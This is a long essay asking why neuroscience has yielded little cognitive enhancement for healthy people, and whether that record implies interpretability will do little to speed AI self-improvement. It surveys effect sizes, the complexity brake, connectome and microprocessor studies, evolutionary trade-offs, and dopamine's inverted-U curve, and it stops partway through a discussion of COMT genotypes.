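# Why neuroscience has produced little human cognitive enhancement, and what that implies for AI self-improvement

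## What counts as cognitive enhancement, and why the question matters for AI

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental performance above its normal level. People have tried to do it with stimulant drugs, with devices that send weak currents or magnetic pulses through the skull, and with computer exercises for memory and attention. The gains so far are limited. *Cognitive enhancement by drugs in health and disease* (Husain and Mehta, 2011) found "relatively modest overall effects" from drugs. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (Caviola and Faber, 2015) compared caffeine and two prescription stimulants with computer training, exercise and sleep, and concluded that all six help somewhat but that none of the drugs radically enhances cognition.

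Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI systems, and some people hope or fear that this knowledge will help those systems make themselves smarter. A sceptic can argue that decades of neuroscience have done little for human intelligence, so there is little reason to expect a partial understanding of an AI system to do much for its intelligence. The strength of this argument depends on why neuroscience has produced so little enhancement, and there are at least four rival explanations.

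### Healthy, rested and without tools

Writers on enhancement disagree about what the word covers. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu, 2014) describes three definitions. The broadest counts any improvement over a person's earlier level, however poor that level was. A stricter one requires the person to end up beyond some fixed point, such as the average for the species. The third counts any improvement that does more than correct an identifiable disorder. Maslen and her co-authors choose the broadest, partly because they think any dividing line rests on a value judgement. That choice may suit a discussion of ethics, but it is too broad for the question of whether brain science can make people smarter, because it does not separate repairing a fault from improving a system that already works.

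The same drug is often a treatment for one person and an enhancement for another. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and modafinil for narcolepsy, and healthy people take both to study or to stay alert. Methylphenidate seems to act mainly in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, in both patients and healthy volunteers (Sahakian, Bruhl and colleagues, 2015, *The impact of neuroscience on society*).

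Fatigue blurs the line further. Sahakian and her colleagues ask whether a jet-lagged or sleep-deprived person who takes a stimulant is restoring normal function or enhancing it, and they leave the question open. If "normal" means the person's own rested level, the stimulant enhances function only when it lifts them above that level. Someone might score 100 on a test when rested, 90 after a sleepless night, and 98 after a sleepless night plus a pill. The pill adds eight points but isn't an enhancement, because the score is still below 100. Their other example, an elderly worker who wants to perform as they did in their twenties, is harder. Ordinary ageing is not an illness and sleep does not reverse it, so a gain there counts as enhancement, though only barely.

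Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, also count external tools as cognitive enhancement. They credit computing and information technology, along with better ways for people to think together, with the most dramatic advances in what people can do mentally. They report that drugs and other biomedical methods typically improve performance on a test task by 10–20%, while memory tricks can improve performance on a narrow memorisation task by more than 1,000%. They add that drugs have broader effects, because one that improved working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) would help with every task that uses it.

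The definition used here excludes writing and computers. A notebook helps a person remember more, but it doesn't change their brain, and inventing paper didn't require neuroscience. Training and schooling count because they do change the brain. Excluding tools leaves out the most successful methods people have found for thinking better, and AI systems can use tools too.

### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

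Every method of enhancement acts on neurons, the cells that carry signals through the brain. Incoming signals raise a neuron's voltage, and it fires at a threshold of about −55 millivolts, according to the Dana Foundation's *How does the brain work*. The electrical pulse runs down a fibre called the axon and releases neurotransmitters at the far end. These chemicals cross a small gap, the synapse, and attach to receptors on the next neuron. Neurons that transmit a signal together form a circuit. Plasticity is the brain's ability to change throughout life in response to experience, and it even lets the brain adapt to some injuries, according to Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* Much of this change takes place at synapses, which grow stronger or weaker with use. Drugs mostly alter signalling by neurotransmitters such as dopamine, noradrenaline, acetylcholine, serotonin and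 glutamate. Methylphenidate, for instance, stops neurons from reabsorbing dopamine and noradrenaline after release, so more of both stays in the synapse. Electrical stimulation changes how readily neurons fire, and training relies on plasticity.

### How large a small effect is

To compare a pill with a training course, researchers need a common unit. The usual one is the effect size, or standardised mean difference (SMD):

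SMD = (average score of the treated group − average score of the untreated group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, shows how to use it to calculate an effect size, with an experiment on 38 children. Half heard a story at 9 a.m. and half at 3 p.m., and then they answered 20 questions about it. The morning group averaged 15.2 and the afternoon group 17.9, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, 2.7 ÷ 3.3, or about 0.8. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

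If a treatment has an SMD of 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of treated people score above the untreated average, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions* (Lipsey et al., 2012) tabulates this conversion for a range of effect sizes. By Coe's figures, the average person in a group of 25 would move from 13th place to 11th. A randomly chosen treated person would outscore a randomly chosen untreated person 56% of the time. Cohen compared an effect of this size to the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old American girls, which is real but hard to see.

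Many standardised tests, including IQ tests, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an SMD of 0.2 is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. Cohen put the IQ gap between people with doctorates and typical college freshmen at about 0.8, or 12 points. Three points could still matter if everybody gained them. Bostrom and Roache cite economic models of lead in drinking water in which a loss of a few points per person has significant effects across a society.

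These numbers are easy to misread in two ways. First, a narrow group of participants inflates the effect size, because the same gain is divided by a smaller spread. A gain of three points is 0.2 standard deviations in the general population, but 0.3 among students at a selective university whose scores have a standard deviation of only 10. A reader who converts that 0.3 back to points using the general population's standard deviation of 15 will get 4.5 points instead of 3. Second, a "10–20% improvement" is hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ on the test. The afternoon children scored 18% higher than the morning children, which was a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores had been spread twice as widely, the same 18% would have been 0.4 standard deviations.

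Most importantly, a gain on one test is not the same as a gain in general cognitive ability, which is what performance on many different mental tests has in common. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles and arithmetic, and IQ scores estimate this shared ability imperfectly. Someone who practises memorising digits will get better at it, but may not get better at anything else. Drugs raise a similar problem. Bostrom and Roache point out that a drug could improve performance on the task in the experiment while slightly harming performance on tasks that nobody thought to test. The "3 points" above illustrate the size of an effect, and would be IQ points in the full sense only if the improvement showed up across a broad set of tests.

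### Weights, interpretability and recursive self-improvement

Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of simple calculations. Numbers called weights determine what the network computes. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this takes little insight, since developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

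Interpretability research explains what a trained network computes internally. Researchers in its mechanistic branch look for the specific parts and algorithms responsible. One of the branch's better-known results concerns modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face (9 + 5 = 2). A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve, but a small network that had learned the task from examples used a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised this only after the network had learned to do it.

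Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when researchers can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as designing better networks. So people in the field hope their work will improve AI systems, as well as make them easier to monitor and control.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, which then make further improvements. A system might write better training code, choose better training data, or run thousands of experiments and keep whatever works. It might also study a network's internals and use what it learned to redesign the network or edit its weights, which is the only one of these methods that depends on interpretability.

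### The brain analogy

The sceptic's argument can now be stated in full. Related arguments appear in the work of the computer scientist Toby Walsh and of Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, all of them doubtful about runaway AI progress. In its barest form it runs:

1. Neuroscientists know a great deal about the brain.
2. Little enhancement of healthy people has followed from that knowledge.
3. Therefore, partial knowledge of an intelligent system does little to improve it.
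4. Therefore, interpretability, which gives partial knowledge of AI systems, will do little to speed their self-improvement.

Every line of this argument is open to dispute. Neuroscientists know a lot about the brain's parts but much less about how those parts produce thought. Sharkey and colleagues note in a footnote that nobody has a mechanistic understanding of how a person composes a piece of text. If this missing knowledge is the kind that would help with enhancement, the brain is a poor test of what partial understanding can do.

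The lack of enhancement may also be partly due to a lack of effort. Bostrom and Roache observed in 2009 that every licensed drug with some potential to enhance cognition began as a treatment for a disease. Regulators had no route for approving a drug that only improves healthy people, and academics struggled to fund research on one unless they could tie it to an illness. But this is only a limited explanation, because drugs that repair damaged cognition are often weak too, even though companies had every reason to look for them. Sahakian and colleagues describe the effects of donepezil and rivastigmine, two Alzheimer's drugs, as "rather weak" on cognitive symptoms in Parkinson's disease and as weak or absent in schizophrenia.

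The argument depends mostly on generalizing from the brain to all intelligent systems, and the brain is its only case. Something peculiar to brains could explain why neuroscience has produced so little enhancement. Applying the lesson to AI also assumes that neural networks resemble brains in the respects that matter. They plainly differ in one of these respects, because researchers can read any weight in a network, change it, run the network again and restore the original. Sharkey and colleagues call this degree of access and control impossible in biological systems. They write that mechanistic understanding could lead to more efficient designs and better training procedures. This is only a possibility, raised by people who work in the field, but if it came true, the analogy's conclusion would be wrong.

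The conclusion is also limited to interpretability. AI systems could improve one another quickly without any understanding of their internals, since training already works without it.

How much of the analogy survives depends on which explanation of the human record is right. An obstacle that comes from skulls or from natural selection need not trouble software, whereas one that comes from complexity might. The four explanations, which are not mutually exclusive, are these:

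- The brain is too complex for partial knowledge to help, and Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake" adds that each advance in understanding a natural system makes the next one harder.
- Evolution has already made most of the cheap improvements, so that a simple change to a healthy brain usually costs about as much as it gains.
- The brain is hard to reach and edit, so that even a scientist who knew what to change would often have no safe way of changing it in a living person.
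- Intelligent systems get better mainly through trial and selection, with understanding playing a small part at most.

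## The view that the brain is too complex for partial knowledge to help

On this view, neuroscience has enhanced people so little because the brain's parts depend on one another in ways that nobody has worked out, so knowing about some of them doesn't tell anyone what to change. People who argue this way often conflate two claims, that the brain is hard to understand and that a partial understanding is useless. There is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second, which the analogy between the brain and AI depends on.

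### The complexity brake

The phrase comes from *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that machine intelligence will race past human intelligence around 2045, an event he calls the singularity. The outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks their argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

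1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster computers.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of brain science, which is unlikely, because science advances irregularly and each advance uncovers a more complicated level beneath it.
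4. Duplicating a brain takes more than a good scan. Someone must also know how the scanned parts behave, and people know little about that.
5. Building an equivalent from scratch is also a long way off, and the same growing complexity slows AI research.

The complexity brake is the second half of step 3. Allen and Greaves say that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. In the passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons and the more of their earlier understanding they have to revise. One of the discoveries on their list, long-term potentiation (LTP), shows how this can happen. LTP is a lasting strengthening of the connection between neurons that have been active together.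 Once researchers knew about it, they needed to know the strength of each connection and the rules by which it changes, as well as which neurons connect to which.

Allen and Greaves expect the growth in complexity behind the brake to end eventually, because the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws. They also allow that powerful new theories could speed up progress. Such theories have simplified other sciences. Chemists had catalogued about sixty elements by 1869, each with its own properties to memorise, when Mendeleev's periodic table put them in an order that also predicted some missing ones. Neuroscience may or may not find a comparable theory. AI Impacts complains that Allen and Greaves offer too little support for readers to judge their claims about the rate of progress, and that a purely qualitative argument cannot show that slow progress will miss a particular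 date. That seems fair, because nobody has measured the brake, though many neuroscientists would recognise the pattern it describes.

One premise of Allen and Greaves's article was that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011). Developers have since trained very capable neural networks without that understanding. This counts against the article as a forecast about AI, but its argument about a "complexity brake" could still be right about brains.

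### Kurzweil's reply from the size of the genome

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. He defended his law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology improves exponentially. He argued that individual projects are unpredictable but their combined effect is regular, just as a gas behaves predictably although each of its particles moves at random. This defence concerns the price and capacity of computers and leaves open whether knowledge of the brain grows in the same way.

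Allen and Greaves had claimed, in Kurzweil's paraphrase, that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil calls this impossible, because the brain's design comes from the genome and cannot contain more design information than the genome does. He puts that information at tens of millions of bytes and the brain's connections at about 100 trillion. At 50 million bytes, each byte would have to account for two million connections, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. Kurzweil concludes that the brain's structure must be massively repetitive, with around a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

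The calculation shows that the instructions for building a brain are short, but not that they are easy to follow or that the finished brain is simple. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can work out perfect play from them. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil had estimated that describing the brain's wiring would take a million times more information than the genome holds. The difference comes from randomness during growth and from experience. He grants that learning adds a great deal of information, and says the same is true of AI systems. That is correct, but it doesn't help his case much, because a short training program can produce a network with billions of weights that its own developers cannot explain.

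Kurzweil also disagrees about how much of the brain researchers need to understand. He wants them to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and then apply whatever methods they find to AI. That plan could produce useful methods long before anyone understood the whole brain.

### Being intelligent and improving intelligence

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expects machines to exceed human intelligence but doubts that runaway growth in their intelligence will follow. His "meta-intelligence" argument is that believers in a runaway confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. This objection would apply even to a system that was already very clever. Walsh is responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who remarked that if people produce a human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably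 soon be able to improve the learning algorithm too. Walsh asks why that should be likely. A program that learns to recognise speech gets better at that task, but this doesn't improve its learning algorithm. Human researchers still have to do that by hard work.

Walsh then turns to people, whom he calls one of the best examples we have of intelligent systems. Learning a particular task is much easier than learning how to learn better in general. IQ scores have risen over the past century (the "Flynn effect"), but only slowly, and Walsh judges that raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful today as it was a hundred years ago. Neuroscience barely existed then, so if it had given people a real way to raise their own intelligence, the effect should be visible by now.

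This is hard to dispute as a description of the human record, but it doesn't explain the record. IQ would have been just as hard to raise if researchers had understood the brain well but had no safe way to alter it, or if evolution had already made the easy improvements. Walsh's machine example is also weak. A speech recogniser cannot write a training program, so its failure to improve deep learning is little evidence about a system that can. The computer scientist Yampolskiy makes this reply more generally in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), arguing that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, and would raise its successor's intelligence if that is possible at all. But he concedes that nobody knows whether it is possible, and he rates meta-intelligence as probably the strongest of Walsh's objections.

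Walsh discusses the complexity brake under a separate heading, diminishing returns. AI systems might keep improving while the problems they must solve to improve further get harder even faster. If each gain is half the previous one, a system that starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 never gets past 2. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains need not have a ceiling. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, though it needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, and neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy has data on which one intelligence follows.

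Yampolskiy gives a better argument for the complexity view, although he leans towards thinking that a runaway will happen. He observes that access to their own source code, DNA, does not put people in a good position to improve themselves, because they do not understand how it creates their intelligence. The effects of upbringing and learning add a further layer of complexity. He concludes that it is not obvious how far an AI would have to surpass human ability to overcome the "complexity barrier" to understanding itself.

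Comparing DNA to source code makes DNA sound somewhat easier to work with than it is. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read, with named parts and comments, whereas a genome is closer to a program's raw machine instructions, without comments. People have also been able to read the whole human genome only since the early 2000s, and software is far easier to edit. Still, Yampolskiy is right that having the complete text of a system is different from understanding it, as two other cases show in more detail.

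### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Neuroscience's methods are hard to test on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them instead on a chip whose workings are already known, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced all its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) exactly. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

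Neuroscientists learn what a brain region does partly by seeing what a person or animal loses when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording first imitated these lesions by disabling the transistors one at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two. The transistors perform simple functions, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it happens to need that function while starting up. A naive researcher might still mistake a transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong for a "Donkey Kong transistor". The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors did.

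Jonas and Kording next tried tuning curves, a standard method for studying single neurons that plots how often a neuron fires against some feature of the world. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the spikes against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning, with curves much like those of neurons, but none of the five shown in the paper had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The most likely explanation is that both the brightness and the chip's computations differ between stages of a game.

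Other methods did a little better. One that tests for influence between regions correctly showed that the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) affect its accumulator, where it keeps results. When the chip ran *Pitfall*, though, this method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, which is obvious to any engineer. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the clock signal that keeps the chip in step and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the results showed what electrical engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

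The methods lacked a good hypothesis about how the chip is organised. Lack of data cannot explain their failure, because the researchers had perfect data on a small, deterministic device with one kind of transistor. Complexity cannot fully explain it either, because people understand this chip completely. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that the problem is worse for the brain. An engineer can describe a chip module by module, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a neat hierarchy of them.

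Jonas and Kording say that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, which evolved and work in parallel on a vast scale. They simulated only the start-up of each game, and think they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating one operation. They also used classic methods, and newer ones may do better. The study shows that a researcher can have a large amount of correct data about parts without understanding the whole. It doesn't show that the data were useless, because nobody tried to improve the chip. A person who knew only that one signal synchronises the chip could try speeding that signal up, and the chip would run faster until its transistors could no longer keep up. Computer hobbyists often do this, though few of them could draw the circuit.

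### Wiring maps of the worm, the fly and the mouse

As with the chip, researchers have a wiring diagram, or connectome, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons in its more common sex. The diagram published in 1986 had a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's underside, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. Later work has filled in and corrected the map, but *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) reports that the functions of many of the neurons are still unknown.

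The map supports some predictions. Emmons used it to divide the network into ten communities of neurons, which correspond to broad categories of behaviour, and to suggest functions for neurons that nobody had studied. The map is most informative about the circuits for movement. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes experiments on hub neurons, which have unusually many connections. The layout of the hubs helps to predict which neurons across the brain are active together, and silencing several hubs disrupts that pattern. But the map cannot predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour, according to the review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*.

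A wiring diagram often doesn't show how strong a connection is, how fast it acts, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. It also omits plasticity and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes an experiment to measure the missing quantities directly, in which researchers activated worm neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The signals did not travel as the anatomy predicted, partly because some neurons communicate through chemicals released outside synapses, which wiring diagrams don't show.

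Newer maps are far larger. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a computer model based on it the same month. Although every neuron in the model followed the same simple rule and nothing learned, activating its sugar-sensing neurons correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a real fly needs to start feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. When they compared this activity with the wiring, they found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other.

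The fly model suggests that partial knowledge of a brain can be useful, because it left out most of what makes a neuron complicated and still got a specific behaviour right. Feeding relies on a short path from taste to muscle, though, and a model that can trace it may not help with memory or reasoning. The neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, who maps human brain tissue, says in FMAI Hub's *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date* that researchers can use such maps to generate hypotheses but not to test them. Testing them requires changing something in a living brain.

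### Copying a brain without understanding it

Some critics reply that nobody needs to understand a brain to reproduce it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that people can already model systems they don't understand by scanning them. He says that brain scans are improving exponentially, and that a detailed enough model will think if thinking depends on the brain's pattern rather than its material.

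The microprocessor example partly supports Cannon. Jonas and Kording's simulation needed the wiring and the behaviour of a single transistor, and someone who didn't know what a register was could still have used it to run the games. But Allen and Greaves say we lack the equivalent knowledge of how neurons behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* includes their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how it flies. Cannon expects scanners to capture function too, and mentions functional magnetic resonance imaging. That technique tracks blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each typically containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it is far from recording what individual synapses do. The worm is a better guide to how hard this is, because researchers have a nearly complete map of its 302 neurons and still cannot predict its behaviour as a whole.

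A faithful copy of a brain would also be no smarter than the original. Cannon has an answer to the claim that AI must wait for neuroscience, but the copy wouldn't enhance anyone until someone learned what to change in it.

### Hard to gain is not the same as useless

Allen and Greaves, Yampolskiy's remark about DNA, the microprocessor and the worm all support the claim that understanding is hard to gain. The claim that partial understanding is useless requires a further assumption, that knowledge helps only when it is nearly complete. A reasonable argument for this is that when a system's parts depend heavily on one another, a researcher who understands one part still cannot predict what will happen when they alter it. In the microprocessor, for example, removing any one of nearly half the transistors stopped every game.

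The treatment of Parkinson's disease shows that partial knowledge of the brain can help. In 1960 researchers found that people who had died with the disease had very little dopamine in the striatum. Within a decade doctors were treating patients with levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, and many who could hardly move became able to walk. Knowing about the dopamine shortage was enough to develop the treatment, even though nobody understood how the striatum controls movement, and much of that is still disputed.

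Levodopa, however, repairs a fault, and researchers can use a fault to work out what to change. If dopamine is too low, they can try to raise it. A healthy brain has no such fault to guide them, so to enhance it they have to know what currently limits its performance. That may be a small piece of knowledge, as it was with the chip's clock, but it has to be the right one. Neuroscientists may not have found the brain's equivalent yet, as the complexity view would predict. A healthy brain may also have no single part that anyone could simply turn up.

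## The view that evolution left few cheap improvements

If no single part of a healthy brain can be boosted to improve thinking, natural selection may be the reason. Human ancestors had a huge number of mutations, which can raise the level of a brain chemical, add receptors to synapses or prolong a stage of growth. A mutation that made people cleverer and had no drawbacks should have spread. Drugs usually make simple changes, and the simple changes that evolution has not already made would then mostly have drawbacks that roughly match their benefits.

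The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig made this case in 2011. They objected to the assumption that more memory, focus or willpower is always better for people, as more memory is for a computer. They argued that anyone who wants to strengthen these abilities with a drug should first explain why people did not already evolve stronger ones. Their own explanation is that cognition involves trade-offs, both within a task and between abilities.

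### Trade-offs in attention and memory

Attention is the clearest case of a trade-off within a task. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, Hills points out that drivers must keep shifting their attention to the right things, so a driver who stays focused on a billboard is in trouble.

Hills and Hertwig make this exact by treating attention as a search problem. Suppose a person works on one idea for t seconds and then needs T seconds to switch to another. The payoff from an idea, F(t), rises quickly at first and then levels off. The payoff per second is F(t) ÷ (t + T), and it is highest when

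F′(t) = F(t) ÷ (t + T)

where F′(t) is the rate at which the current idea is still paying off. In other words, people should drop an idea once it pays no better than the average they get by moving on. Hills and Hertwig plot an example with T = 5 and F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t). The best time works out at about 2.9 seconds, with a payoff of 0.104 per second. Giving up after one second yields only 0.075, and persisting for ten yields 0.067. A drug that lengthens attention could therefore help a distractible person, but it would cost a well-balanced one more than a third of their output if it kept them on each idea for ten seconds.

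Trade-offs between abilities follow from diminishing returns. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of some resource, and performance at each is the square root of its share. With an equal split, both score 7.07. Moving 20 units from the second to the first raises the first to 8.37, a gain of 1.30, and lowers the second to 5.48, a loss of 1.59. Hills and Hertwig expect the loss to exceed the gain wherever evolution has settled on a stable balance, because otherwise selection would have kept shifting it.

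Hills and Hertwig's examples of the drawbacks of greater cognitive ability vary in quality. One rests on a single man, Solomon Shereshevskii, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades. He had an apparently limitless memory but struggled to recognise faces because he remembered every change of expression. Another is that people with a large working memory often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are supposed to ignore, which seems more like good concentration than a handicap. A third is the hypothesis that selection for intelligence raised both IQ scores and the rate of certain inherited nerve diseases among Ashkenazi Jews. The evidence for it is circumstantial, and chance in a small founding population may explain the diseases just as well.

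People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, which seems to count against the idea that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. But there could still be trade-offs if some people have more of whatever their abilities share. Similarly, people with large houses tend to have expensive cars because some households have more money, even though every household has to choose how much to spend on each. This explanation is a problem for the view that human brains are already as good as they can be, since it suggests that the total amount people have to divide among their abilities can vary too.

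### The evolutionary optimality challenge

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turned the same idea into a test for proposed enhancements. They ask why people have not already evolved a change if it would be an improvement, and they accept three kinds of answer.

Conditions may have changed since the brain evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce. A treatment that gave people more mental energy and burned more calories could have starved a hunter-gatherer, but many people today would gladly take it. The demands on attention have changed too. Hunter-gatherers who concentrated on one thing for hours might have missed a predator, but office workers need to ignore distractions to get much done. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore consider drugs that aid concentration promising. They are warier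 of using caffeine or modafinil to replace sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

People may also want things that natural selection does not favour. Selection favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, and mathematical talent may have done little for that. Even so, Bostrom and Sandberg ask how a proposed mathematics drug would reduce fitness. If it made people spend less time looking for a partner, a user might accept the tradeoff. If nobody can think of an answer, the drug may have a harmful effect that nobody has noticed. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of mice engineered for better memory that were also more sensitive to pain.

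Other improvements may lie beyond evolution's reach. No mutation could have put a silicon chip in the brain. Some improvements need several changes at once, each harmful alone, so a species gets stuck at a local optimum. Every small change then makes the design worse, even though a larger change would make it better. A genetic engineer could make all the changes together. Evolution is also slow. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Some useful variants may therefore still be rare.

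The test helps decide which proposals deserve suspicion, but it depends on guesses about prehistory. A determined researcher can usually think of an evolutionary story to argue either for or against a drug. Bostrom and Sandberg recognise this problem and offer the test as a supplement to clinical trials. In their 2021 update, Bostrom and colleagues also answer two critics, Powell and Buchanan, by denying that they assume evolution produces optimal designs. They say they are looking for places where it doesn't, and that overrating evolution would only produce too many false alarms.

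Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a blunter version as a teenager, which he called Algernon's law after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose artificially raised intelligence does not last. It holds that any simple way of making people much more intelligent would have been a net disadvantage to their ancestors. He later added that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so making one part larger or faster may stop others from working properly. For example, the frontal cortex grew as apes became human, but he warns that enlarging it further would not simply continue the trend. He may overstate how delicate brains are, since they keep working through illness, injury and decades of ageing. However, a brain that compensates for damage may also counteract attempts to enhance it, which would be another reason it is hard to improve.

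### The price of a larger or faster brain

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains why adding neurons or making them faster has growing drawbacks, though either might seem a surer way to raise intelligence than altering the brain's chemistry.

A newborn's brain already uses about 65% of the baby's energy, and the baby's head has to fit through a pelvis narrow enough for walking. A larger brain also needs longer connections, so signals take longer to cross it unless its axons get thicker. To carry signals twice as fast, an axon has to be roughly four times as wide and use four times the energy. Thicker axons also push the neurons further apart, which lengthens the connections again.

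Smaller neurons could sit closer together, but their signals would be noisier. Neurons produce electrical pulses by opening and closing tiny valves called ion channels, which heat can also trigger at random. A thick axon has enough channels for these errors to average out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

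Laughlin doubts that these costs set a hard limit on intelligence and expects diminishing returns instead. Primate evolution supports his view. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, but in primates neurons stay almost the same size, so a larger brain holds many more of them. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Primates therefore evolved a large improvement that rodents did not, and it may not have been the last.

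Some of the drawbacks of a larger brain also matter much less than they did. An adult who burns 1,600 calories a day at rest uses about 320 of them in the brain. If energy use rose in proportion to size, a brain 10% larger would need another 32 calories a day, or about a third of a banana. Caesarean sections have relaxed the limit on the size of a baby's head. These are good examples of Bostrom and Sandberg's changed conditions, but nobody knows how to make a healthy brain 10% larger, and any method would have to start well before adulthood.

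### Dopamine and the inverted-U curve

The best evidence for a delicate balance in the healthy brain concerns dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead used for planning and working memory. *The Signaling and Pharmacology of the Dopamine D1 Receptor* describes experiments in which researchers infused drugs directly into this area in animals. Both blocking and stimulating one type of dopamine receptor, D1, made working memory worse. Performance therefore follows an inverted-U curve, rising with D1 activity up to an optimum and then falling. According to *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates*, strong stimulation beyond the optimum can suppress activity in the area and block new input, so the animal keeps repeating old responses.

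If people sit at different points on this curve, the same drug should help some of them and harm others. Researchers often test this by grouping volunteers by their scores on a placebo and then comparing how each group's scores change on the drug. This method can mislead because someone who had an unlucky day on the placebo will probably do better next time even without the drug, so low scorers will seem to gain from it and high scorers will seem to lose.

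Studying genes avoids the problem, because they don't change from day to day. The enzyme COMT breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and people inherit a more active version (val) or a less active one (met) from each parent. The difference accounts for a fourfold variation in the enzyme's activity, according to *Effect of COMT Val108/158 Met genotype on frontal lobe function* (2001). People with two val copies should have less prefrontal dopamine and be to the left of the peak, while people with two met copies should already be close to it.

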